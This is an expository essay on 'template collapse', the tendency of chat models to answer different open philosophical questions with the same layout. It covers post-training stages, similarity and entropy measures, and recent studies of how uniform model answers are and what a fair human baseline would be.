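# Template collapse: why chat models answer open philosophical questions alike, and what this shows about post-training

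## How a chat model comes to answer an open question

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer users in conversation, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People often ask these models open questions, which have several defensible answers and no agreed one: whether free will exists, what makes a life good, whether lying is ever right. The answers tend to follow the same sequence: a hedge, a list of the main positions, a balanced assessment and often a closing question about the user's opinion. This sequence is a template, and template collapse occurs when the template is nearly the same whichever open question the user asks. Researchers disagree about how uniform the answers are, what causes the uniformity and whether it does any harm.

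*Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (Çalık and Akkus, 2025) includes one small chat model's full answer to the question "What is the meaning of life?" The answer opens with the hedges that the matter has been "debated by philosophers, theologians, and pretty much everyone for centuries" and that meaning is "a personal thing". It then lists five goods (connection, purpose, growth, joy and legacy) and explains each in a sentence or two. It favours none of them, since "the meaning of life is different for each person", and ends by asking, "What do you think? What gives your life meaning?"

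Very little of this depends on the subject. The same frame would work for a question about friendship or success if the list had five different nouns. The verdict that meaning varies from person to person does have some content. It is a disputed position in philosophy, even if it reads here like a refusal to take one.

This example is flawed because it comes from a version of Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, that Çalık and Akkus had retrained to sound casual. Their instructions for producing the preferred training answers included "keep the chat flowing with questions", which partly explains the closing question. But the same instructions also allowed opinions and discouraged sounding like a Wikipedia page, and the model still gave a list without choosing a favourite. Çalık and Akkus also show an official, unmodified chat model using the same layout to answer a question about its favourite childhood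 memory. It says it has no memories, lists five that people might cherish, and asks for the user's own.

Newer models do not always follow the pattern. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reproduces GPT-5.4's answer to a user who had made a lot of mistakes in the past year and wanted to know what to do. The answer gives seven numbered pieces of advice and suggests a therapist or mentor if the trouble is serious. It does not survey positions or close with a question. But the user wanted practical help and had not asked about a philosophical problem.

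Labelling moves like these requires separating an answer's wrapping from its substance. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), raters do this with the help of colour-coded examples. One example is a short story that is easy to separate because it sits between "Sure!" and a hope that the user will like it. The answer about the meaning of life is harder to separate because its hedge and verdict are part of both the wrapping and the substance.

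### One draw from many possible answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

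P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the answer, and the bar means "given". Suppose that after the question "Does free will exist?" a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "Philosophers" as the first word, 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". About seven runs in ten will then begin like a survey of the field. If the model samples "No", the rest of the answer has to continue from that word, so one early token can largely determine the position of a three-hundred-word answer.

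An answer is one sample from a distribution over possible answers. The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw, and the top-p setting discards the least likely tokens.

A user normally sees only one answer and cannot tell from it whether the next would have been different, so researchers have to sample repeatedly. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 per prompt at the lower temperature of 0.6. Wingate and colleagues only wanted to know whether answers mention religion. They asked each of 27 models each question once, because informal trials had suggested that this did not vary between runs. One answer per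 question may be enough to detect a yes-or-no feature, but it isn't enough to measure how widely a model's answers range.

### What each stage of training works on

Training sets the probabilities in stages. The companies behind the most widely used chat models don't publish the details, so much of the evidence on causes comes from smaller models whose developers release their data and intermediate versions. One example is the Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI, which includes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Along with its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute gave access to every stage from the first training data to the finished model.

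In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to make each token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant and simply continues the text it receives. Given "What is the meaning of life?", it may well produce an answer, but it may also produce more essay questions, a forum argument or the opening of a sermon, since its training text contains all of these.

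Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the text now consists of requests paired with these answers. If most of the examples share a layout, the model becomes more likely to use it.

Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects judgements about which of two answers is better, trains a reward model to predict them, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, the version that preference training started from. Direct preference optimisation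 (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against the reference model.

The specimen model went through this kind of training. Çalık and Akkus instructed a large model to write a chatty answer and a formal answer to each question, and marked the chatty one as preferred. For a question about universal basic income, the preferred answer includes the phrase "definitely an interesting concept", while the rejected one begins "Good day" and mentions "ongoing debate among experts". DPO on 10,884 such examples took under two and a half hours on two processors. Voters, most of them high school students, then judged the retrained model's answers more human-like than the original's about nine times in ten. A fairly small amount of preference training can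 thus greatly change the style of a model's answers.

The last common stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts mathematics problems, programming exercises or requests with strict formatting rules, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. No program can check an answer about free will, so any effect of this stage on answers to open questions is mostly a side effect, unless the developer also has another model grade them.

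Olmo 3 has two main lines, Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Karouzos and colleagues list what the 7-billion-parameter versions trained on:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (shared) | 6 trillion tokens of text, then 100 billion more from a second mix | the same |
| SFT | about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | starts from the Think SFT model; about 2.2 million further examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 |
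| DPO | about 200,000 pairs | about 260,000 pairs, including some that a GPT model judged |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts with checkable answers | the same stage |

Throughout this table, other language models write the example answers and judge responses. A phrase like "human feedback" can therefore mislead readers about where the preferences come from, at least in recent open models. The habits of one developer's model can also pass into another's through the training data.

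The two lines overlap. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers trained the Instruct model on the reasoning examples first because this improved its mathematics and programming without making its answers longer. Not all developers use the same order of stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the open model Apertus 1.5, which goes through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. It also covers a version of Olmo 3 that skips SFT and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Such variants let researchers see what happens when one stage is missing.

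### The chat format

A chat model still works by continuing text, and the chat format marks that text as a conversation. Software wraps the user's message in role markers and special tokens, which users do not normally see. One marker shows where the user's turn begins, another shows where it ends, and a third opens the assistant's turn, after which the model starts to generate. Post-training examples use the same format, so the markers become a strong cue for assistant-like text.

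The chat format makes it awkward to compare a chat model with its own base model. *Mind the Gap* (2025) collected stories from both. It gave the base models the beginning of a story to continue, and gave the chat models either the same beginning or a request in the chat format. If the chat models had received only chat requests, any difference in the stories could have come from either the model or the form of the prompt.

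The format usually also has a slot for standing instructions, called the system prompt. Wingate and colleagues left it empty to imitate an ordinary user. Consumer apps generally fill it with the company's own instructions, so the answers people see there may differ somewhat from those in the studies. Reasoning models add another pair of markers around their reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues removed that part before measuring, so their figures describe only the final answers.

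### Two measures of likeness

When answers are short enough to count, entropy measures how widely they spread. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Four equally likely answers give an entropy of 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and a single certain answer gives 0. If one of four answers has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, although all four can still occur. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy, H, gives the equivalent number of equally likely answers, which here is about 1.2.

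*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures the entropy of models' answers to survey questions, using 200 calls per question at temperature 1.0 and ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and articles. On the question about occupation, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.73 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.82. If these scores are in bits, they are equivalent to fewer than two equally likely occupations for Qwen and about fourteen for Llama. Both are chat models of similar size, so the degree of collapse evidently varies between such models.

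Entropy computed over exact wording doesn't show how similar long answers are. Fifty long answers about free will are nearly always fifty different strings, so their entropy would be the maximum of 5.6 bits even if they all made the same points in the same order. Researchers first have to group the answers, for instance by the position they take, or use a measure that tolerates differences in wording.

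The usual choice is the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where the top is the sum of the products of matching entries and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. Take three answers with toy embeddings of just two numbers: A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (4, −3). Each has length 5. A and B score 24/25, or 0.96. A and C score 0, and B and C score 7/25, or 0.28. The average over the three pairs is about 0.41. Jiang and colleagues take the same average over the 1,225 pairs that 50 answers make, while Karouzos and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a measure of variety.

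A similarity score means little without a point of reference. In Jiang and colleagues' data, randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found a median of about 0.11 for answers to different prompts. But any two competent answers to the same prompt, whether written by people or models, would score higher than that because they share a topic, a language and usually a tone. Scores from different embedding models are also not comparable.

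A high similarity score also does not show that two answers agree. Karouzos and colleagues tested the finished Think model on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics. Its answers had an average similarity of about 0.91, but a separate program, which judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, found more contradiction than agreement among them. They could not tell whether the contradictions were real differences of position or incoherence. Either way, the embedding similarity score did not reflect them, which matters for philosophical questions because a single "not" can separate two opposed answers.

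Three questions follow. The first is how alike the answers are, beyond what any two answers to the same question would share. The second is what makes them alike, since the sampling settings, the preferences, the example answers and the pretraining text could all contribute. The third is whether the similarity matters for the people who read the answers and for the safety of the systems that give them.

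## What template collapse means

Answers can be alike in three ways. A model may give similar answers when users ask the same question again, which is within-question similarity. Different models may give similar answers to the same question, which is between-model similarity. A model may also give answers to different questions that are alike except in subject matter, which is across-question similarity. None of these implies the others. For example, a model with one stock answer about free will and a very different one about lying has very high within-question similarity but low across-question similarity.

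Each kind of similarity can occur at three layers of an answer: layout, argument and stance. Layout is the answer's visible form and the order of its moves. Argument is the reasons it gives, and stance is the position it takes and how firmly it takes it. The table shows what sameness would look like for questions about free will and lying. Compatibilism, in the bottom row, is the view that people can have free will even if every event has prior causes.

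| Layer | Within-question | Between-model | Across-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | One model's answers on free will always run from a hedge to a closing question | Two models both use this order for free will | The same order appears in answers on lying |
| Argument | The answers always cite brain research, then moral responsibility | Both models cite these two things | Answers on both subjects argue that the dispute turns on the definition of a word |
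| Stance | The answers always favour compatibilism | Both models favour compatibilism | Answers on both subjects favour the middle position |

People notice more than one of these layers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had annotators rate 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, and later for similarity of meaning and of form. The overall ratings correlated more strongly with meaning (0.71, controlling for form) than with form (0.33, controlling for meaning). Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with the ratings of form, so a study that relies on it alone can miss a shared layout.

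### Whether the moves depend on the question

Template collapse is about the link between the question and the template. Let X be the question and Z the sequence of moves in the answer. The entropy of Z then splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the total variety of move sequences over all questions. H(Z|X), the conditional entropy, is the average variety among answers to a single question. I(X;Z), the mutual information, is the difference between the two. It measures how much you can learn from the moves about which question the user asked. Its minimum is zero, when the moves are independent of the question, and it cannot exceed the entropy of the questions. Template collapse means that I(X;Z) is close to zero.

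Suppose users ask four questions equally often, so I(X;Z) is at most 2 bits. Four imaginary models would score as follows. The last two columns give the chance that two of a model's answers share a template.

| What the model does | H(Z), in bits | I(X;Z) | Variety within a question | Same template, same question | Same template, different questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one fixed template per question, different for each | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
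| Draws one of four templates at random, whatever the question | 2 | 0 | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| Uses one template for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Has four templates for each question, all distinct | 4 | 2 | 2 | 25% | 0% |

The bottom row has sixteen equally likely sequences, so its entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Knowing the question narrows these to four, which leaves 2 bits, so the question accounts for the other 2.

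The model with a fixed template per question and the model that draws at random both have a total of 2 bits, so counting the different templates in a large batch of answers cannot show whether a model has collapsed. A more practical check, based on the last two columns, is to compare how often two answers to the same question share a template with how often two answers to different questions do. Under template collapse, the two rates should be the same. In a small sample, templates will seem to depend somewhat on the question by chance, so a researcher should also shuffle the question labels and see how much dependence remains.

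The identity describes one model at a time. For answers pooled from several models, the variety within a question splits again, with M standing for the model:

H(Z|X) = I(M;Z|X) + H(Z|X,M)

The first term on the right measures how much you can tell from the moves about which model wrote the answer, and it is low when the models are alike. The second measures the variety within each model. If a group of models all used the same four templates, one for each question, the models would be completely alike without any template collapse.

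### Leaving out the subject matter

Z has to exclude the subject matter. If Z were the full text, anyone could identify the question from almost any paragraph, since an essay on free will mentions free will. I(X;Z) would then be at or near its maximum of 2 bits, even for a model that changed only the nouns from one answer to the next. So Z may record that an answer lists four positions and ends with a balanced verdict, but not which positions they are.

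Qiu and colleagues' measurements show how much this choice matters. They collected answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended questions and computed the distances between them. Measured by embeddings, answers from different models to the same question were 0.176 apart on average, while randomly paired answers, nearly all to different questions, were 0.895 apart. On a measure of how answers open, the same two averages were 0.324 and 0.357, and for closings they were 0.304 and 0.327. Answers to different questions are thus much further apart than answers to the same question when measured by embeddings, but only slightly further apart when measured by their openings or closings.

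Two answers by one model to the same question had openings only 0.068 apart, so the opening looks like a habit of the model. This evidence is indirect because most of the random pairs differ in both model and question.

A researcher also has to decide what counts as a move. If the only categories are beginning, middle and end, every answer has the same template, but a category like "mentions determinism" makes the template depend on the subject matter. Stance has the same problem. Compatibilism can't be an answer to a question about lying, so comparing stances across questions requires more abstract categories, such as "takes a firm side" or "prefers the middle position".

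In *QUDsim*, Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed one method for this kind of abstraction. They had GPT-4o divide a text into segments, remove names and details, and write the implicit questions that each segment answers. Two segments match if each answers the other's questions. The researchers tested this on stories, obituaries and blog posts by three models from 2024. Some of the prompts came in pairs that differed only slightly. In one pair, the head of NASA has to explain to the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat, or, in the variant, that the Earth is the centre of the solar system.

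Gemini 1.5 Flash answered both prompts with nearly the same story, in which officials brief a leader on a secret, give reasons for the deception and reflect on the burden of preventing upheaval. GPT-4o's story for the flat-Earth prompt had that structure too. A human writer given the same prompt wrote a recollection of memories, so the prompt did not require that plot. The models' obituaries of different people were also more alike in structure than those written by humans. But the sample contained only ten human texts, and none of the material was philosophical. The study shows that one can measure across-question similarity, but it gives little evidence of how strong that similarity is in current models' answers to open questions.

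### Template collapse in trained agents

Wang, Gui and colleagues named template collapse in *RAGEN-2* (April 2026). They studied language-model agents that write out their reasoning before acting in an environment, often over several turns. Most of the experiments trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and programming. During training, the reasoning could turn into fluent boilerplate that would suit any puzzle. Entropy did not reveal the problem, because the boilerplate still varied from one attempt to the next.

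In this work X is everything the model has in front of it before it reasons, and Z is the full text of the reasoning. To estimate the link between them, Wang and colleagues used a retrieval test:

1. Collect several reasoning texts for each of P prompts.
2. Have the model compute how probable each text is after every one of the prompts.
3. Count how often the prompt that actually produced a text makes it most probable.

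If the reasoning is unrelated to the prompt, the test succeeds at the chance rate of 1/P, where P is the number of prompts, or 1.56% with 64 prompts. A graded version starts with the log-probability of a text under its own prompt and subtracts its log-probability under an even mixture of all the prompts. The difference approaches zero under collapse.

In training runs without any countermeasure, retrieval accuracy fell before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, a graded measure of dependence on the prompt had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Dependence was therefore the better warning sign, but the correlation was only moderate and there were clear exceptions. In one, training on just the best and worst attempts at each prompt raised success on the box-pushing puzzle from 12.9%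 to 16.8%, although measured dependence dropped from 0.83 to 0.20.

Wang and colleagues explain the collapse as a problem of signal and noise. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training favours those that earn more than the average for that prompt. If all the attempts earn about the same reward, there is almost nothing to learn from them. In symbols, with R as the reward,

size of the task update ≤ C × √Var(R|X)

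where C reflects how strongly the model's parameters affect its outputs. Two other pressures act in the same update: a penalty for leaving the reference model and, in many setups, a bonus for entropy. The researchers sorted prompts into six groups by the variance of their rewards. The task part of the update grew with that variance, while the part from the penalty and bonus stayed flat. On prompts with little variance, training consists mostly of pressure that has nothing to do with the task, and the reasoning drifts towards text that fits every prompt.

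To test this, they ranked the prompts by reward variance and trained four models, each on one quarter of them. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, success on the box-pushing puzzle was 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the measure of dependence was 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73. Dropping low-variance prompts during ordinary training raised success on the same puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9%. The gains were smaller on most other tasks, and a few results got worse.

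This is good evidence that weak reward signals contribute to collapse in these agents. The role of the penalty is less clear, because it pulls the model towards a reference model whose reasoning may also depend on the prompt. According to an argument in an appendix to the paper, staying close to the reference model preserves any such dependence in principle.

Another result in the paper applies to any model. If a model uses a template that is independent of the question with probability α, and otherwise answers as before, the mutual information between question and template is at most (1 − α) times its old value. For example, if the imaginary model with a fixed template for each of four questions uses a shared fifth template half the time, its dependence on the question, I(X;Z), falls from 2 bits to 1, while the total variety of its templates, H(Z), stays at 2 bits.

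Wang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, because they require high variety among the responses to each question. Of the four imaginary models, only the one that draws templates at random would qualify. They would call the use of one template for everything "low-entropy collapse". The broader sense is more useful for open questions, because the template is unrelated to what the user asked whether it is fixed or drawn at random. Because essays name their subject, Wang and colleagues' test would also need to be changed to compare moves instead of full text.

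The mechanism may not carry over to essays on disputed questions either, since Wang and colleagues demonstrated it on agent, mathematics and programming tasks. A reward model that gave nearly equal scores to all competent essays on free will would produce the kind of weak signal they describe. But if it consistently preferred balanced surveys, the signal would be strong, and training could produce a template through a different mechanism.

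### Mode collapse, model collapse and justified agreement

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on one or a few of the acceptable answers to a prompt. It lowers H(Z|X), whereas template collapse lowers I(X;Z). The imaginary model with one fixed template per question has mode collapse in its layouts but no template collapse. The model that draws templates at random has template collapse but no mode collapse in its layouts, and the model with one template for everything has both.

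Researchers use "mode collapse" in slightly different ways. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies it to any loss of variety from reinforcement learning, and adds that the loss can be beneficial or harmful. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) says a model has collapsed if its outputs are more alike on average than those of a chosen target. It also found models with the opposite problem, whose outputs were more varied than the target's. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

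The distinction between variety within and across prompts is older than the term template collapse. In slides on their 2023 paper with colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and Mediratta separate "per-input" from "cross-input" diversity and report that both were lower after RLHF than after SFT. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier. The measures used the outputs' wording and content, so they did not isolate the template.

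Model collapse is a different phenomenon, the degradation that occurs when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. The terms "model collapse" and "mode collapse" are easy to confuse. EleutherAI, a research organisation, lists the paper on mode collapse in fine-tuning as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) gives a simple mathematical case. Each round draws a fixed number of points from a bell curve, estimates the curve's variance from them, and uses that estimate as the variance of the next round's curve. After enough rounds, the variance is almost certain to be close to zero, even though each estimate is correct on average, because the errors multiply. For example, if the variance were equally likely to shrink or grow by half in each round, one round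 of each would leave it at 0.5 × 1.5, or 75% of its starting value.

Template collapse is a state of a single model and doesn't require such a chain of generations. Training on another model's answers, as Olmo 3's developers did, can pass on a template in one step. *The Price of Format* (2025) uses "template" differently, to mean the chat format.

Agreement can also be justified. A model that gives 391 every time someone asks for 17 × 23 is correct, though its answers have no variety. Some moral questions may be similar because the reasons on one side are overwhelming. A shared layout may also be justified if it explains disputed questions well. People use standard forms too. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), which compares argumentative essays by language models and two groups of human writers, found an ending that resolves the argument in 76% of the models' essays and in 67% and 69%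 of the human ones. The difference was not statistically significant. A low I(X;Z) is therefore not a fault in itself, and it should be compared with the value for human writers on the same questions.

One way to tell justified agreement from collapse is to change the question so that the reasons change. For example, we can ask a model about lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, then about lying to a customer about a car's brakes. If the model's verdicts follow from reasons, they should differ between the cases, at least in firmness. Giving the same verdict on the same case every time would not count against the model.

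### Two hard cases

A model that answers "it depends" to every question shows template collapse at the level of stance, because I(X;Z) is zero. Its arguments may still be informative, since the answer can depend on the consequences when the question is about lying and on the meaning of "free" when it is about free will. Z leaves out these details because they belong to the subject matter. The measure would therefore give the same score to a thoughtful contextualist, who believes that the right answer varies with circumstances, and to a model that says "it depends" out of habit.

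A follow-up question can help distinguish a real conditional view from a verbal habit. If the user supplies the missing circumstances, a model with a real conditional view should give a definite answer that varies with those circumstances, while a model with a verbal habit will repeat "it depends". *Saying More Than They Know* suggests, as a plausible interpretation rather than a demonstrated fact, that models may learn phrases such as "remains an open question" as a surface pattern and use them when the evidence is not really undecided. Balanced answers complicate the picture, because a single answer that sets out every reasonable position (Overton pluralism) may contain a variety of views even if its verdict never changes.

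Suppose a model always makes the same moves in the same order, but its verdict on free will is "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. Its layout has collapsed completely. Its stance has 1 bit of variety within the question, so the stance does not show mode collapse. Whether it shows template collapse depends on the other questions. If the model also says "yes" half the time about whether lying is ever right, its stance does not depend on which of the two questions it is asked, and I(X;Z) for stance is zero. If it says "yes" 90% of the time on one question and 10% on the other, and users ask both equally often, I(X;Z) is about 0.53 bits and the remaining 0.47 bits are variety within a question.

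Something close to this happens when users ask for variety. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had five models write essays on 195 questions from a New York Times debate series and compared them with the human contributions. In one condition, they told the models to vary their claims, reasons and argumentative flow as widely as possible. On questions with two clear sides, the share of essays in favour fell from 56.1% to 49.6%, almost exactly the human figure of 49.7%. This share pools many debates, so it doesn't show how evenly the essays split on any one of them. With this instruction, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human ones.

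The layout changed much less. The essays still tended to open with a thesis, support it and end with a proposal, despite the instruction to vary the flow. Direct argumentation made up 89.7% of their paragraphs, compared with 71.5% for the human writers, who used more exposition.

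## How alike the answers are, and compared with what

*Artificial Hivemind* (October 2025) reports the best-known figures on how alike chat models' answers are. Jiang and colleagues chose 100 requests from about 26,000 open-ended ones that people had sent to a chatbot. These include writing a short blurb to introduce an invented religion and explaining what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. They tested more than 70 models and give detailed results for 25.

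When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some models used the same phrases word for word, and two of them once returned identical text.

The paper's main example is the request "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings, and reported that the answers "form just two primary clusters", one in which time is a river and another in which it is a weaver.

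### What a null is

We compare a measured score with the null, which is the score we would expect if nothing were wrong. If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 throws, we suspect the coin because we know a fair one gives about 50 and seldom more than 60. For chat models, the null has to describe a set of answers without collapse, and it isn't obvious where to find such a set.

Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of answers to different requests, which have low similarity scores, as their baseline. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), they found that only about one such pair in 2,000 scores as high as 0.8. But they objected that this baseline is far too low, since any two people's answers to the same request would also score above it.

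Schaeffer and colleagues therefore built a stricter baseline from answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as the metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. They used the original answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared, and separated the ideas in two ways. For 50 prompts, a clustering program grouped the answers by their embeddings. For 15 prompts, a language model assigned each of 100 answers per prompt to one core idea.

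Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. About 32% and 20% of these pairs, respectively, exceeded 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. So much of the similarity in *Artificial Hivemind* comes from answering the same prompt in the same language and at about the same length.

Some of the similarity remains unexplained. In the original data, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate among pairs with different ideas by the first method and 3.1 times the rate by the second.

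This remainder is hard to interpret because the harder null has two flaws with opposite effects. It contains only pairs of answers with different ideas, but in any group of people, some will occasionally have the same idea, so an ordinary human sample could also exceed the null. Every answer in it also comes from a chat model, so if the models share a way of writing, this raises the null and hides part of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing to the similarity of answers on different topics, but they could not tell whether it adds to the similarity of answers on the same topic.

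In a test of how well similarity scores detect shared ideas, a pair of answers with the same idea scored higher than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps repeating one idea.

Another of the original statistics had no null to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request from the pool of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had contributed to them. The average was about 8. If each model gave a distinct kind of answer, the average would be 1. If the models were interchangeable, the 50 answers would resemble a random draw from the pool. Each model would have a 12.5% chance of being absent, so the expected number would be 25 × 0.875, or about 22. The observed 8 is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody knows what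 number 25 human writers would produce.

### The river and the weaver

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most were released in 2025 or 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They added eleven topics, such as love, food and the Internet, and chose them before collecting any answers.

When the researchers clustered the full embeddings with three different methods, they found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic rather than two. A two-dimensional map keeps only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, so it can make answers look more tightly grouped than they are.

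They then had a language model read all 750 metaphors about time and note what each one compares time to. A river appears in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors. In the original answers from the 43 models, a river appears in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

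*Artificial Hivemind* described the answers incorrectly, but the correction hardly makes the models look more varied. The answers have one dominant idea, the river, instead of two. Much of the variety around it comes from five models that often replied with several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors is below two. This is consistent with the many clusters, since the answers made 49 distinct points about the river.

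Time was also a favourable example, because it had the highest within-question similarity of the twelve topics, 0.854. Food had the lowest, 0.741. The most common idea accounted for about 70% of the answers on time and on change, but for less than 25% on nature, beauty, hope and silence. Answers evidently converge much more on some topics than on others, so a single topic can't show what is typical.

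Across all twelve topics, answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.805. This is consistent with the original result, so by this measure the newer models' answers were no more varied.

Chat models may compare time to a river because people have done so since antiquity, and a group of human writers might do so just as often. Finding out requires asking people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this in a small pilot with three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers they paid for, and did not use them.

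### What the revision changed

Jiang and colleagues published a revised version of their paper in October 2026, the month after the critique. It differs from the first version on the main points in dispute:

| Subject | First version, October 2025 | Revision, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors about time | "just two primary clusters" | "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", with the weaver as the secondary one |
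| Random pairs of answers | the reference point for the similarity scores | "not a matched baseline" |
| Remedies | "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level" | methods that leave the model unchanged are "an important part of the solution" |

The last change matches another part of the critique, which found that rewording the request increased the measured variety. The similarity figures are the same in both versions, and the revision still describes a "pronounced" effect and calls it a long-term safety risk. Its 31,250 human annotations are ratings of the models' answers, so they can't show how varied people's own answers would be.

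### Comparisons with people

That same month, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) published the closest thing to the missing baseline in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from a collection of conversations that volunteers had written for training chatbots. Most of the prompts had answers from three or more people. They then drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 models, with the same sampling settings and embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

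Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers by different people. This comparison is lopsided, because one person who answered the same question 50 times would also repeat himself. Davey and colleagues defend it by arguing that people hear from many other people but often consult only one chatbot. It is fairer to compare different models with different people. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, which cuts the gap by about half, from 0.200 to 0.093.

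In 12 of the 13 languages, the models' answers were more alike than people's. The reverse was true in Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than the human average. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models that often produced gibberish outside English, which a similarity measure based on embeddings counts as variety.

The models' answers were four times as long as the human ones, and longer texts may be more alike because they make more of the same points. Davey and colleagues checked this by cutting every answer to its first 500 characters. The gap in similarity between one model's answers and different people's answers hardly changed, with either another embedding model or a measure that counts shared four-character strings. They did not run this check on the comparison between different models, so length may account for some of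 the 0.093.

Since these studies share an embedding model, we can put their figures on one scale:

| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, model answers with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
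| Same prompt, same model, metaphors | 0.81 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model, chat prompts | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Small differences in the table are not reliable, because the studies used different prompts and languages, and some figures are medians while others are means. The largest increase in similarity is from different prompts to the same prompt, and it has nothing to do with collapse. People's answers score a little lower than model answers that express different ideas. Chat models may therefore share a way of writing, which would mean that the harder null was somewhat too high.

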